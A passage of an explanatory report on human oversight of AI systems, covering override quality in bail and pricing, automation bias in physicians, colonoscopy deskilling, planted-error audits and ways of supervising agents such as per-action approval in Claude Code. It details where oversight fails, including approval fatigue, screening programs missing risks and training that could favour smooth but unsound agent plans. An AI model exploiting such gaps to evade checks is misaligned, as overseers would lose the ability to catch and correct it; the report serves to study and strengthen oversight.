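In the bird task, people using the AI got 17 more answers right per 100 than the AI did alone, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors. In the hotel review task, where people were only slightly better than guessing, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

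A later analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, which produces text or other content, and shares almost no studies with the earlier one. Its release of 26 October 2026 draws on 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons. It also found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

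Some details of this update may change, because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The second result is also based on only 171 of the comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. Likewise, a company that compares its assisted staff only with unassisted staff can show that the AI helps them, but not whether they improve on the AI.

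Both analyses set a slightly harsh standard by comparing the combination with whichever scored higher in the experiment, people or AI. When the two are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck. This bias is too small to explain a *g* of −0.54, but it could account for some of the loss when people and AI perform about equally well. Results also vary enormously between studies, so the averages give a deployer reason to measure its own overrides but can't replace that measurement.

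In the earlier analysis, showing people an explanation of the AI's answer made no significant difference, but in the later one, people gained more when the AI explained its answers. The later analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The three earlier experiments that divided the work this way had similar results, but the evidence was too weak to prove anything. An insurer could try this by having the program check whether a policy covers a scan while a doctor judges whether the patient needs it.

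### What good overriders do differently

The bail study is the best source on why some people override well, because it compares good and bad overriders in the same job. The two groups of judges had similar demographics, politics and experience. They overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a deployer can't find its good reviewers by looking at who overrides least. The defendants for whom they overrode it also looked similar on paper. The only clear difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

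The good judges differed from the others in how they used private information, meaning anything a reviewer knows but the algorithm does not. Angelova and colleagues tested for this with a method that other organisations could copy. Using only the data available to the algorithm, they trained models to predict the judges' own release decisions. Such a model shows what a judge would decide if she applied her usual habits to the recorded facts with perfect consistency. The good judges made better decisions than the models of themselves, so they must have been drawing on something useful outside the data. The other judges did worse than their models, which means that whatever they added was mostly noise.

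The judges usually decided before the hearing, using a report of a few pages. Their "private" information included facts in this report that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charge, whether the defendant had a telephone, and warnings from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to the officer's warnings, which predict more. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges named mental health, drug use and money. Some of the useful facts were already written down, so the city could also add them to the algorithm and leave judges less to weigh themselves.

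The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct. The job encourages this mistake because judges may hear about the people they should have jailed, but they never learn which of the people they jailed would have behaved well.

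*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both can make the same errors.

Feedback can improve overrides, but it has to be easy to interpret. The fashion chain Zara gave its country managers a program that recommended prices for clearance sales. A pilot in 2008 had raised revenue by almost 6%, but after the full launch in 2010 managers often ignored the recommendations. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) traced this to an old habit of setting prices by how quickly stock would run out. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers were 2.3% more likely to deviate from the recommended price for each additional week of remaining stock.

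Zara first added the expected revenue to managers' screens, which had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes, managers of franchised shops followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%. Revenue also rose, which matters because following recommendations more often is an improvement only if they are better than what the managers would have done.

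Feedback to individual reviewers should warn that small samples are unreliable. A reviewer who was right in 12 of 20 overrides could have a true precision anywhere from 36% to 81%. Even with hundreds of cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges beat the algorithm but generally not which ones. Restricting overrides for a type of case, as the car-parts results suggest, is usually safer than taking the power to override away from a person because of a bad month.

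### Simulating what would have happened

Sometimes it is impossible to tell from outcomes, expert review or experiments whether an override was right. When a safety driver takes control of a self-driving test car (a "disengagement"), nobody sees what the software would have done next. Randomly blocking the driver's brakes to find out would be unacceptably dangerous, so developers use counterfactual simulation to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

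After a driver takes over from a self-driving car, engineers use the car's sensor recordings to rebuild the scene in a simulator, including the road, the other vehicles and any pedestrians. They start the simulation just before the driver took over and let the software keep control. If the simulated car hits something, the override probably prevented a collision, and the speed and angle of the impact indicate how bad it would have been. If the car stops in time, the override was probably unnecessary. They then repeat the simulation with small changes, such as a slightly wetter road or a faster pedestrian, because the outcome of a near miss may depend on details that the sensors measured imprecisely.

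The hardest part is deciding what other road users would have done. The simplest simulation replays their recorded movements. But if the real driver braked and the software would not have, the car behind was reacting to braking that never happens in the simulation. Replaying its movements can produce a collision that the driver behind would have avoided, or miss one that would have happened. Engineers can simulate drivers who react instead, but then the result depends on how realistic those drivers are. To make its results credible, a developer should test its simulated drivers against real traffic and publish how often changing the assumptions changes the result.

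An unnecessary takeover can still be a good decision. Suppose the simulation shows that the software would have stopped one metre short of a cyclist. The safety driver could not have known this, and waiting to find out could have killed someone. If an unnecessary takeover costs the equivalent of $10 in delay and a prevented collision saves $100,000, then by the break-even formula, takeovers are worthwhile as long as more than one in 10,000 prevents a collision. A company that criticised drivers for unnecessary takeovers would teach them to wait too long.

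The same approach applies outside traffic. An engineer who stops a program from deleting files can rerun it on a copy to see which files it would have deleted. This test is more reliable than a traffic simulation because files do not react to what the program does. The outcome of a loan or a medical treatment depends mostly on how the person responds, so a simulation would mainly repeat its builder's assumptions.

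### Turning corrections into rules, tests and training data

A verified override can also improve the model, so that reviewers don't keep correcting the same mistake. The easiest way is to write a rule. Suppose an insurer's doctors override 40 refusals of follow-up scans after cancer treatment, and a blind check finds that 36 of the overrides were right. The insurer can then have the system send all such requests straight to a doctor. A rule takes effect at once and anyone can read it, but rules accumulate and eventually contradict each other, so each needs an owner and a review date.

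Asking reviewers why they disagree with an algorithm can reveal a bigger fault in it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite five studies in which developers improved an algorithm after learning why its users deviated from it, for example because it left out a cost or an incentive. At Zara, users deviated out of habit, so the company changed the screen but not the calculation.

Verified overrides also make good test cases. Each test case should contain the original inputs, the right answer and the reason for it. A new version of the model has to pass these tests before release. They should include overrides that turned out to be wrong, because the model was right in those cases and should stay right. Developers must keep the test cases out of the training data, or the new version may pass by memorising them.

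Training on corrections is the most powerful method and the easiest to get wrong. In the example at the start of this section, the log of the reviewer's final answers to the 1,000 cases contains 58 errors, 38 that she introduced and 20 that she missed. A new model that reproduced this log perfectly would be right 94.2% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the old one. If an expert first checks the 68 overrides, about 7% of the cases, and reverses the bad ones, only the 20 missed errors remain and the log is 98.0% correct. Finding those 20 requires sampling the cases where the reviewer accepted the model's answer.

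People's decisions can still be worth learning from when they are inconsistent. Huelden and colleagues cite a field experiment in which researchers used salespeople's past prices to build a model of how they set them. The model's recommendations raised the company's profits, presumably because it applied the salespeople's knowledge more consistently than they did. The bail study suggests a limit to this approach. A model trained on the judges' decisions did better than the weaker judges but worse than the best ones, because the data didn't capture what made the best judges good.

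Another problem is that reviewers usually see the model's answer before giving their own. Suppose a model estimates a car repair at $4,000. An assessor working alone would have said $6,000, but after seeing the model's estimate she changes it to $5,000. If the developer treats $5,000 as the truth, the next version is trained on only half of the correction. The gap between the two estimates also shrinks, which the developer may take as a sign that the model is accurate.

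This influence can be strong in bail decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed it can expect less blame if something goes wrong. If a court later trained a new model on these decisions, the training data would partly reflect the old model's lenient recommendations. To avoid this, a deployer can have some staff decide a random share of cases before they see the model's answer, as in shadow mode, and give those decisions priority in training.

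The choice of which cases to review can also bias a model trained on them. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 flagged expense claims, of which 400 are invalid, and leaves 9,000 others unreviewed, of which 90 are invalid. Invalid claims make up 40% of the reviewed sample but only 4.9% of the total. A model trained only on the reviewed claims has no routine claims in its training data and may treat far too many as suspicious. Training only on the overrides is worse because the reviewer rejected the old model's answer in every case, so the new model can learn to reverse correct answers.

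The remedy is to add a random sample of the unflagged claims, reweighted as in an audit. If reviewers check 300 of the 9,000, about three will be invalid. That is too few for a model to learn much about what such claims look like, but enough to keep it from overestimating how common they are. The retrained model must then pass the same comparison with the old version as any other update.

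## Keeping reviewers able to catch errors

A reviewer who has time, the right file and permission to override can still approve a wrong answer. Her catch rate, the share of the model's errors that she notices and corrects, falls if she trusts the model too much or stops paying attention. It can also fall over the years as she loses the skill to judge a case without the model. These problems look alike in the records but need different remedies.

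### Automation bias

Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately putting errors in the advice they give people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which taught them to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. A random half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half received recommendations without errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, with little difference between the groups.

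Graders who did not know which group each physician was in gave average reasoning scores of 84.9% to the group with error-free advice and 73.3% to the other group. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The second group's advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the gap in those cases was probably about twice as large.

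The trial is good evidence that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, even after training and with more than 12 minutes for each case. It does not show how much of the gap is automation bias, because the comparison group received correct advice. If physicians scored 80% without advice, 95% with correct advice and 65% with wrong advice, the gap between the groups would be 30 points, but wrong advice would have lowered their scores by only 15 points. A third group without any advice would have separated the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice.

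In everyday work the effect may be harder to detect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The specialists' notes did not differ detectably from those of colleagues whose patients had not used it. The trial's report calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content, which is too strong, because the notes would also look the same if the chatbot had suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. The comparison also did not test what doctors do with wrong advice. In the Kenyan clinics, more than half of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes.

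### Anchoring and fluent text

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It can affect even a reviewer who has no special faith in computers, like the car assessor who settled halfway between the model's estimate and her own. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI system more often if they saw its decision before forming their own. Most review screens show the model's answer first because checking an answer is quicker than working one out, but a review that starts from the model's answer is not an independent second opinion.

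Language models can also make errors harder to catch because they can write a wrong answer in the same assured prose as a right one, whereas a colleague who is unsure may hesitate or leave gaps. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A researcher could test how much fluency itself matters by giving reviewers the same wrong answer in polished and in clumsy wording.

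The evidence on citations is better. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone. They then saw the answer of a program called CORA with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the cases in which only the physician or only the program was right at first.

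| What happened | Physician thought a source supported CORA's answer | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small. The physicians also judged the sources themselves, so those already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have been more likely to decide that its sources supported it. An experiment that attached supportive-looking sources at random would show whether the citations caused the switch.

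Relying on the sources was still sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, but on only 65.8% of the others. The physicians also trusted CORA too little overall. The published counts imply that its own answers were right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, five percentage points more than the physicians achieved with its help. Making them more sceptical of every answer could therefore have lowered their accuracy. They needed a way to recognise the few wrong answers that looked well supported.

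### Rare errors and too many cases

Reviewers also miss errors because they stop looking for them. If a model is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who checks 200 cases a day will encounter about two errors a day. At 0.1%, she will encounter about one a week, and finding nothing in the other checks will make checking seem unnecessary. A more accurate model can therefore lead to more wrong final decisions. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its errors. Then 1% of final decisions are wrong. If a new version is wrong in only 2% of cases but reviewers catch only 40% of its errors, 1.2% of final decisions are wrong.

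Reviewing finished cases can be dull even when they are eventful. The eight tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues found plenty to comment on in the learning assistant's conversations, but they called the work tiring, boring and tedious. One eventually stopped wanting to read the conversations. Faas and colleagues suggest that people reviewing logs struggle with repetition, whereas people watching a system live struggle because too little happens.

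Overload can also produce empty approvals. The insurer's doctor has time to read 96 files a day at five minutes each. If she receives 120, she must either leave 24 unread or spend only four minutes on each. Either way, the records may show 120 completed reviews. Rushing can be worse than leaving files unread, because she may miss something in any of the files and nobody can tell which.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

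The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators of automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people slow or unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails, usually in a situation the designers did not foresee.

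Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than the old routine work did, and operators keep such skills by using them. Automation removes that practice. It also leaves operators with a poorer grasp of what is happening when they take over, because they have been watching instead of controlling. Bainbridge added that the first operators of automated plants could rely on skills they had learned through manual control, which the next generation would not have.

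She also doubted that people can stay alert just by deciding to. Vigilance experiments had found that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants tried to enforce attention by having operators write down instrument readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. Reviewers can tick a compulsory "I have checked this" box just as inattentively.

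Bainbridge's argument that skill fades without practice applies to a claims handler who now sees only the unusual claims. A reviewer who works through every file in full still gets some practice, so if Bainbridge is right, skill should fade fastest where review is shallow.

### Colonoscopy after the introduction of AI

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting program in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors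 had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. However, these growths are rare, and a moderate change could easily have gone undetected in this study.

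It is hard to tell whether the program caused the drop, because the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Anything else that changed that winter could have caused it. The later patients were slightly younger and more often men, though the result held after adjustment for age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The actual rise was probably larger, because the study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the program was introduced.

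Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A letter printed beside *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) gives this some support. It cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was on. Doctors who have learned to wait for the program's marks may keep waiting when it is off. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

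A later Norwegian trial did not find this effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that doctors were less likely to find such a polyp after their exposure to AI than before it.

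| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The apparent rise among inexperienced doctors occurred mostly because several doctors with low detection rates performed only a few examinations in the last phase. The odds ratio accounts for this.

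The interval for experienced doctors excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. Both results could also be right. The program did not raise detection among the experienced Norwegians, so they had little reason to depend on it. The Norwegian trial also measured them after the program was removed, over about 100 or more examinations for most of them, which would give a bad habit time to fade, whereas the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian phases came in a fixed order, so other changes over time could have hidden a loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, is also reassuring. Given these results, skill loss in colonoscopy remains possible but unproven.

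### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

In an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent requires following a plan with many steps, remembering what the agent has done and judging each step as an expert would. They argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities this takes, including critical thinking, attention and knowledge of the field. The people who have worked with agents the longest could then be the least able to correct them.

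They add that the damage could spread to the agent, because developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and may train the next version on it. If a tired overseer approves any plan that reads smoothly, training will favour smooth plans over sound ones, and smooth plans are even harder to check. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and does not report any observed cases.

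Mitchell and colleagues review other research and report no experiment of their own. Some of the evidence they cite is about neighbouring activities, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That is weak evidence about whether an engineer will notice that an agent has deleted the wrong file. Other evidence comes from developers who describe their work as numbing or say they feel distant from the code they review. These reports are a good reason to investigate, but people are often poor judges of their own attention. The paper lacks the study its central claim needs, which would measure the share of errors the same overseers catch before and after months of work with agents, and compare them with a similar group working without agents.

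They do answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people will fail. Still, several of the protections they recommend take little enough effort to be worth adopting before the question is settled.

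### Planted errors

A deployer can measure the catch rate by planting known errors in the reviewers' work. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Suppose an insurer plants 100 wrong recommendations among a month's cases and its reviewers correct 70. Their catch rate on planted errors is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 78%.

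The insurer can use this catch rate to estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they also corrected 35 real errors among 2,000 recommendations that month, the model probably made about 35 / 0.70 = 50, and the reviewers missed about 15. The ends of the interval give a range of 10 to 23 missed errors.

The estimate is too optimistic if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, as they often will be. If reviewers caught 35 errors but catch only 50% of real ones, the model made 70 errors and 35 got through. People who invent errors tend to make them clear-cut, such as a scan approved for the wrong leg. Errors that reviewers caught in the past are also a biased source, because they were easy enough to catch. Errors that reviewers missed and that came to light through a complaint or an appeal are better ones to plant.

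Planting errors may also make reviewers look harder, because they see more errors than usual. In the example, 100 planted errors raise the share of wrong recommendations from 2.5% to about 7%. Looking harder would help reviewers whose attention wanders, but it would also make the measured catch rate higher than their usual rate. Planting ten errors a month disturbs the work less, but it takes ten months to collect 100.

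Small samples are a poor basis for judging individual reviewers. One who catches seven of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate from 40% to 89%. Even for a whole team, a drop from 70 to 60 errors caught out of 100 could easily be chance, while a drop to 55 probably is not. The insurer should also count wrongful overrides, since a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error. It must also prevent planted errors from taking effect if reviewers approve them. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones.

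Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss planted errors. The proposal is sensible, but they have not tested whether reviewers catch more errors afterwards.

### Judging before seeing the answer

The direct remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's answer. Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial partly followed this rule. They saw the program's risk score before reading the images, but saw its marks only afterwards.

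Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer does not fully protect people from wrong advice. Every physician in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered alone first, yet they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer straight away, so it cannot show how many more they would have abandoned without answering first. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, found that the AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or the second opinion. This result concerns average accuracy, and the order may matter more when the AI is wrong.

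The rule also slows review, because the reviewer has to work out every case herself. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. An annoyed reviewer can type any answer just to reveal the model's. It makes sense to require a first judgement for the most serious decisions and for a random share of the others. The recorded judgements also show how often reviewers change their minds and whether the change was right.

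### Explanations and warnings

Explanations meant to help reviewers find flaws in wrong answers can also make those answers more convincing. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnosis they were shown, although some of the explanations contained errors.

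In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a language model's reasoning did not help much either. Physicians saw the model's answer on their second attempt at a case and its reasoning on the third. When the model's answer was biased, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from 6 to more than 5,800. The measure also combines physicians the model misled with those it failed to help.

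Warning reviewers about specific answers looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

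The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light also does more than remind physicians to be careful, because it shows them three other models' assessments of the answer. Those models may detect errors inserted by a researcher more easily than errors ChatGPT makes naturally, since language models can share the same gaps. A green light on a shared error could do harm, just as the seemingly supportive sources did. Before relying on such a signal, a deployer should test it on real errors from its own records.

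### What a better interface can do

The three-month study by Faas and colleagues, published in October 2026, instead tested changes meant to make the tutors' work more bearable, on the theory that people who find a task pointless will not do it well for long. After two months with the old interface, the tutors received a filter for choosing conversations, a way to save them for later and a page for sharing them with other tutors. They could also message students and receive comments on their own feedback. At the same time, the researchers revised the assistant's instructions to reflect what the tutors had written.

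The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page most. The filter let them pick varied conversations, which made the work less monotonous, and sharing gave them a sense of community. In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery than before. However, they still doubted whether their corrections had any effect, because the assistant had changed only once. Screen design cannot resolve those doubts if the organisation does not act on the corrections.

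The tutors in the study also had no agreed standard for a good answer, which would undermine any measurement of the catch rate. One tutor noticed having criticised opposite things in different conversations. Someone has to decide what counts as an error before reviewers can catch it. Faas and colleagues argue that the teaching team or the provider should decide, and that otherwise the decision falls to whichever tutor happens to read the conversation.

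The study is best read as a source of ideas, because it covered only eight tutors using the new interface for about three weeks. It recorded how the work felt and did not count errors caught. A filter that lets reviewers choose interesting conversations could lower the catch rate if the dull ones contain the serious mistakes, so the deployer should still assign some cases at random. The tutors also enjoyed learning from the assistant, which Faas and colleagues warn about. A reviewer whose idea of a good explanation comes from the system is less able to judge it independently.

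### Time budgets, rotation and practice

A time budget limits reviewers to the number of cases they can read properly. If the insurer's doctor spends an hour of her day on breaks and questions, her limit falls from 96 files to 84. The insurer should record any further cases as unreviewed, which is safer than having them reviewed in name only. It can also watch for reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, a pattern that Mitchell and colleagues describe. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures, for example by leaving a file open while they do something else.

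Time alone is not enough, as the physicians in Pakistan showed. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also propose enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. Breaks address tiredness within a day. Rotating people between assisted and unassisted work is meant to preserve their skill over months, and it also produces answers that the model has not influenced. Mitchell and colleagues give reasons for these measures but no trial results. A deployer could test the measures by introducing them in some teams first and comparing the share of planted errors caught by teams with and without them.

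To maintain skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend deliberate practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation. They interpret the Polish result as a sign that doctors shift their effort to other parts of the task when a tool reliably does one part. They think this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is unavailable or wrong.

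The Polish study suggests that switching the AI off is not enough. After the program arrived, the doctors still performed 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies without it. If AI did cause the drop in detection, doing nearly half of their work unaided did not prevent it. But these were ordinary examinations, in which a doctor who misses an adenoma usually does not find out. Practice is likely to be more useful if people learn what they missed, for instance by working through recorded examinations without AI and then seeing the confirmed findings.

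Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. To reliably detect a drop in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% in unaided colonoscopy, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period, far more than one doctor performs in a few months. Each reviewer could also work through a set of old cases with known answers once or twice a year, without the model. Such a set can include many more adenomas than a normal week's patients, so it can reveal a decline sooner.

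## Supervising agents that take many steps

When a model reads a scan or scores a loan application, the reviewer has one answer to judge. An agent makes many small decisions to reach a result, and some take effect before anyone has seen them. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this difference with an agent built for an office task. In the paper's example, a PhD student must schedule four speakers for four dates in a university seminar. The agent writes to the speakers, collects the dates they can make, reminds those who do not answer and assigns the dates.

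The student can't specify everything in advance, such as how formal to be with a famous professor, so the agent has to settle many such questions itself. Its errors also carry forward. If the first email gives a wrong date, every reply will answer the wrong question, and the final schedule may still look tidy. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody corrects it. The chance of at least one error is about 10% over 10 steps but about 40% over 50. (This treats errors as independent and ignores the ones an agent notices and repairs itself.)

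Some actions, such as sending an email, also can't be undone. And an agent can work faster than a person can read. If it takes 300 actions in an hour and each needs 20 seconds to check properly, checking them all takes 100 minutes. The person checking usually has something else to do too. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an agent is trying to get a task done while judging whether each step is accurate and safe.

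The table follows the seminar through six ways of supervising the agent. Many deployers combine several of them.

| Design | In the seminar task | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The student approves every email before it goes out | A wrong or tactless email | Problems that arise only from several emails together, and whatever the student approves unread |
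| Approval of a plan | The student approves "ask all four speakers which dates suit them" | A misunderstood goal | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and events nobody foresaw |
| Permissions by type of action | The agent may read and draft freely but must ask before sending | Risky types of action, if the student checks them | Harm from a permitted type, such as a wrong date in the calendar |
| Watching with the power to interrupt | The agent sends emails itself while the student follows along | Mistakes that build up slowly, such as too many reminders | Quick, irreversible mistakes, and anything that happens while the student is away |
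| Automated screening | A second program checks each email and holds back doubtful ones | Risks the program recognises, at any hour | Risks it does not recognise, or wrongly believes the student has authorised |
| Review of the finished work | The student checks the completed schedule | A wrong result that someone can still change | Harm done along the way, and errors behind a plausible result |

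### Approving each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. The weakness of this design is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%.

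If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, an attentive user would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A test that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 people to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

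The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would, and the true catch rate in ordinary work may be higher. If the dangerous prompt appeared after a set time, the people who had already answered 50 prompts would include the fastest clickers, who may never have read carefully. That could also have contributed to the decline over a session. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces these prompts. Still, the measured catch rate was so low that even if the true rate is much higher, prompt-by-prompt approval would not be a strong safeguard.

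Even a careful approver can miss a problem that arises only from several actions together. For example, a student might approve an agent's email offering 7 November to one speaker, then approve another offering the same date to a second speaker. Each email is fine on its own, but if both speakers accept, the student has double-booked the date.

### Approving the plan

Reviewing a plan means reading a few lines instead of dozens of messages. People also seem to think harder about plans. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some users probably rejected plans because they had changed their minds, so the 39% is not an error rate.

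Approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A plan also cannot cover everything. In the seminar example, one professor asks to speak by Zoom, which the student never considered, so the agent must recognise that its instructions do not cover the request and ask the student.

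Long and colleagues tested that ability on 100 invented situations. When the program's instructions included examples and the student's existing rules, it correctly judged whether to involve the user 93% of the time, compared with 79% when they included neither. Once the student answers that Zoom is allowed, the system saves this as a rule for later speakers. This reduces interruptions, but a concession to one speaker may not suit the next, so the student should check how broadly the system has worded the rule.

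### Permissions by type of action

The student can also decide once which kinds of action need approval. The agent could be allowed to read the inbox and draft emails without approval, required to get approval before sending, and forbidden from deleting messages. This lets the student focus on the actions that matter most.

People who tried the seminar agent similarly distinguished between letting it draft emails and letting it send them. Ten participants used it in simulations on two consecutive days and rated their comfort on a seven-point scale. Their average rating rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8 for drafting emails, and from roughly 3 to 4.3 for both drafting and sending them. Comfort with letting it send clarification emails unsupervised hardly changed, because the agent must work out what is unclear and ask the right question. Long and colleagues also ran three real deployments,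 in which two organisers kept the right to approve every action. The results show where people want control, but not whether the participants' growing comfort was justified, because the study did not measure how many bad emails they would have stopped.

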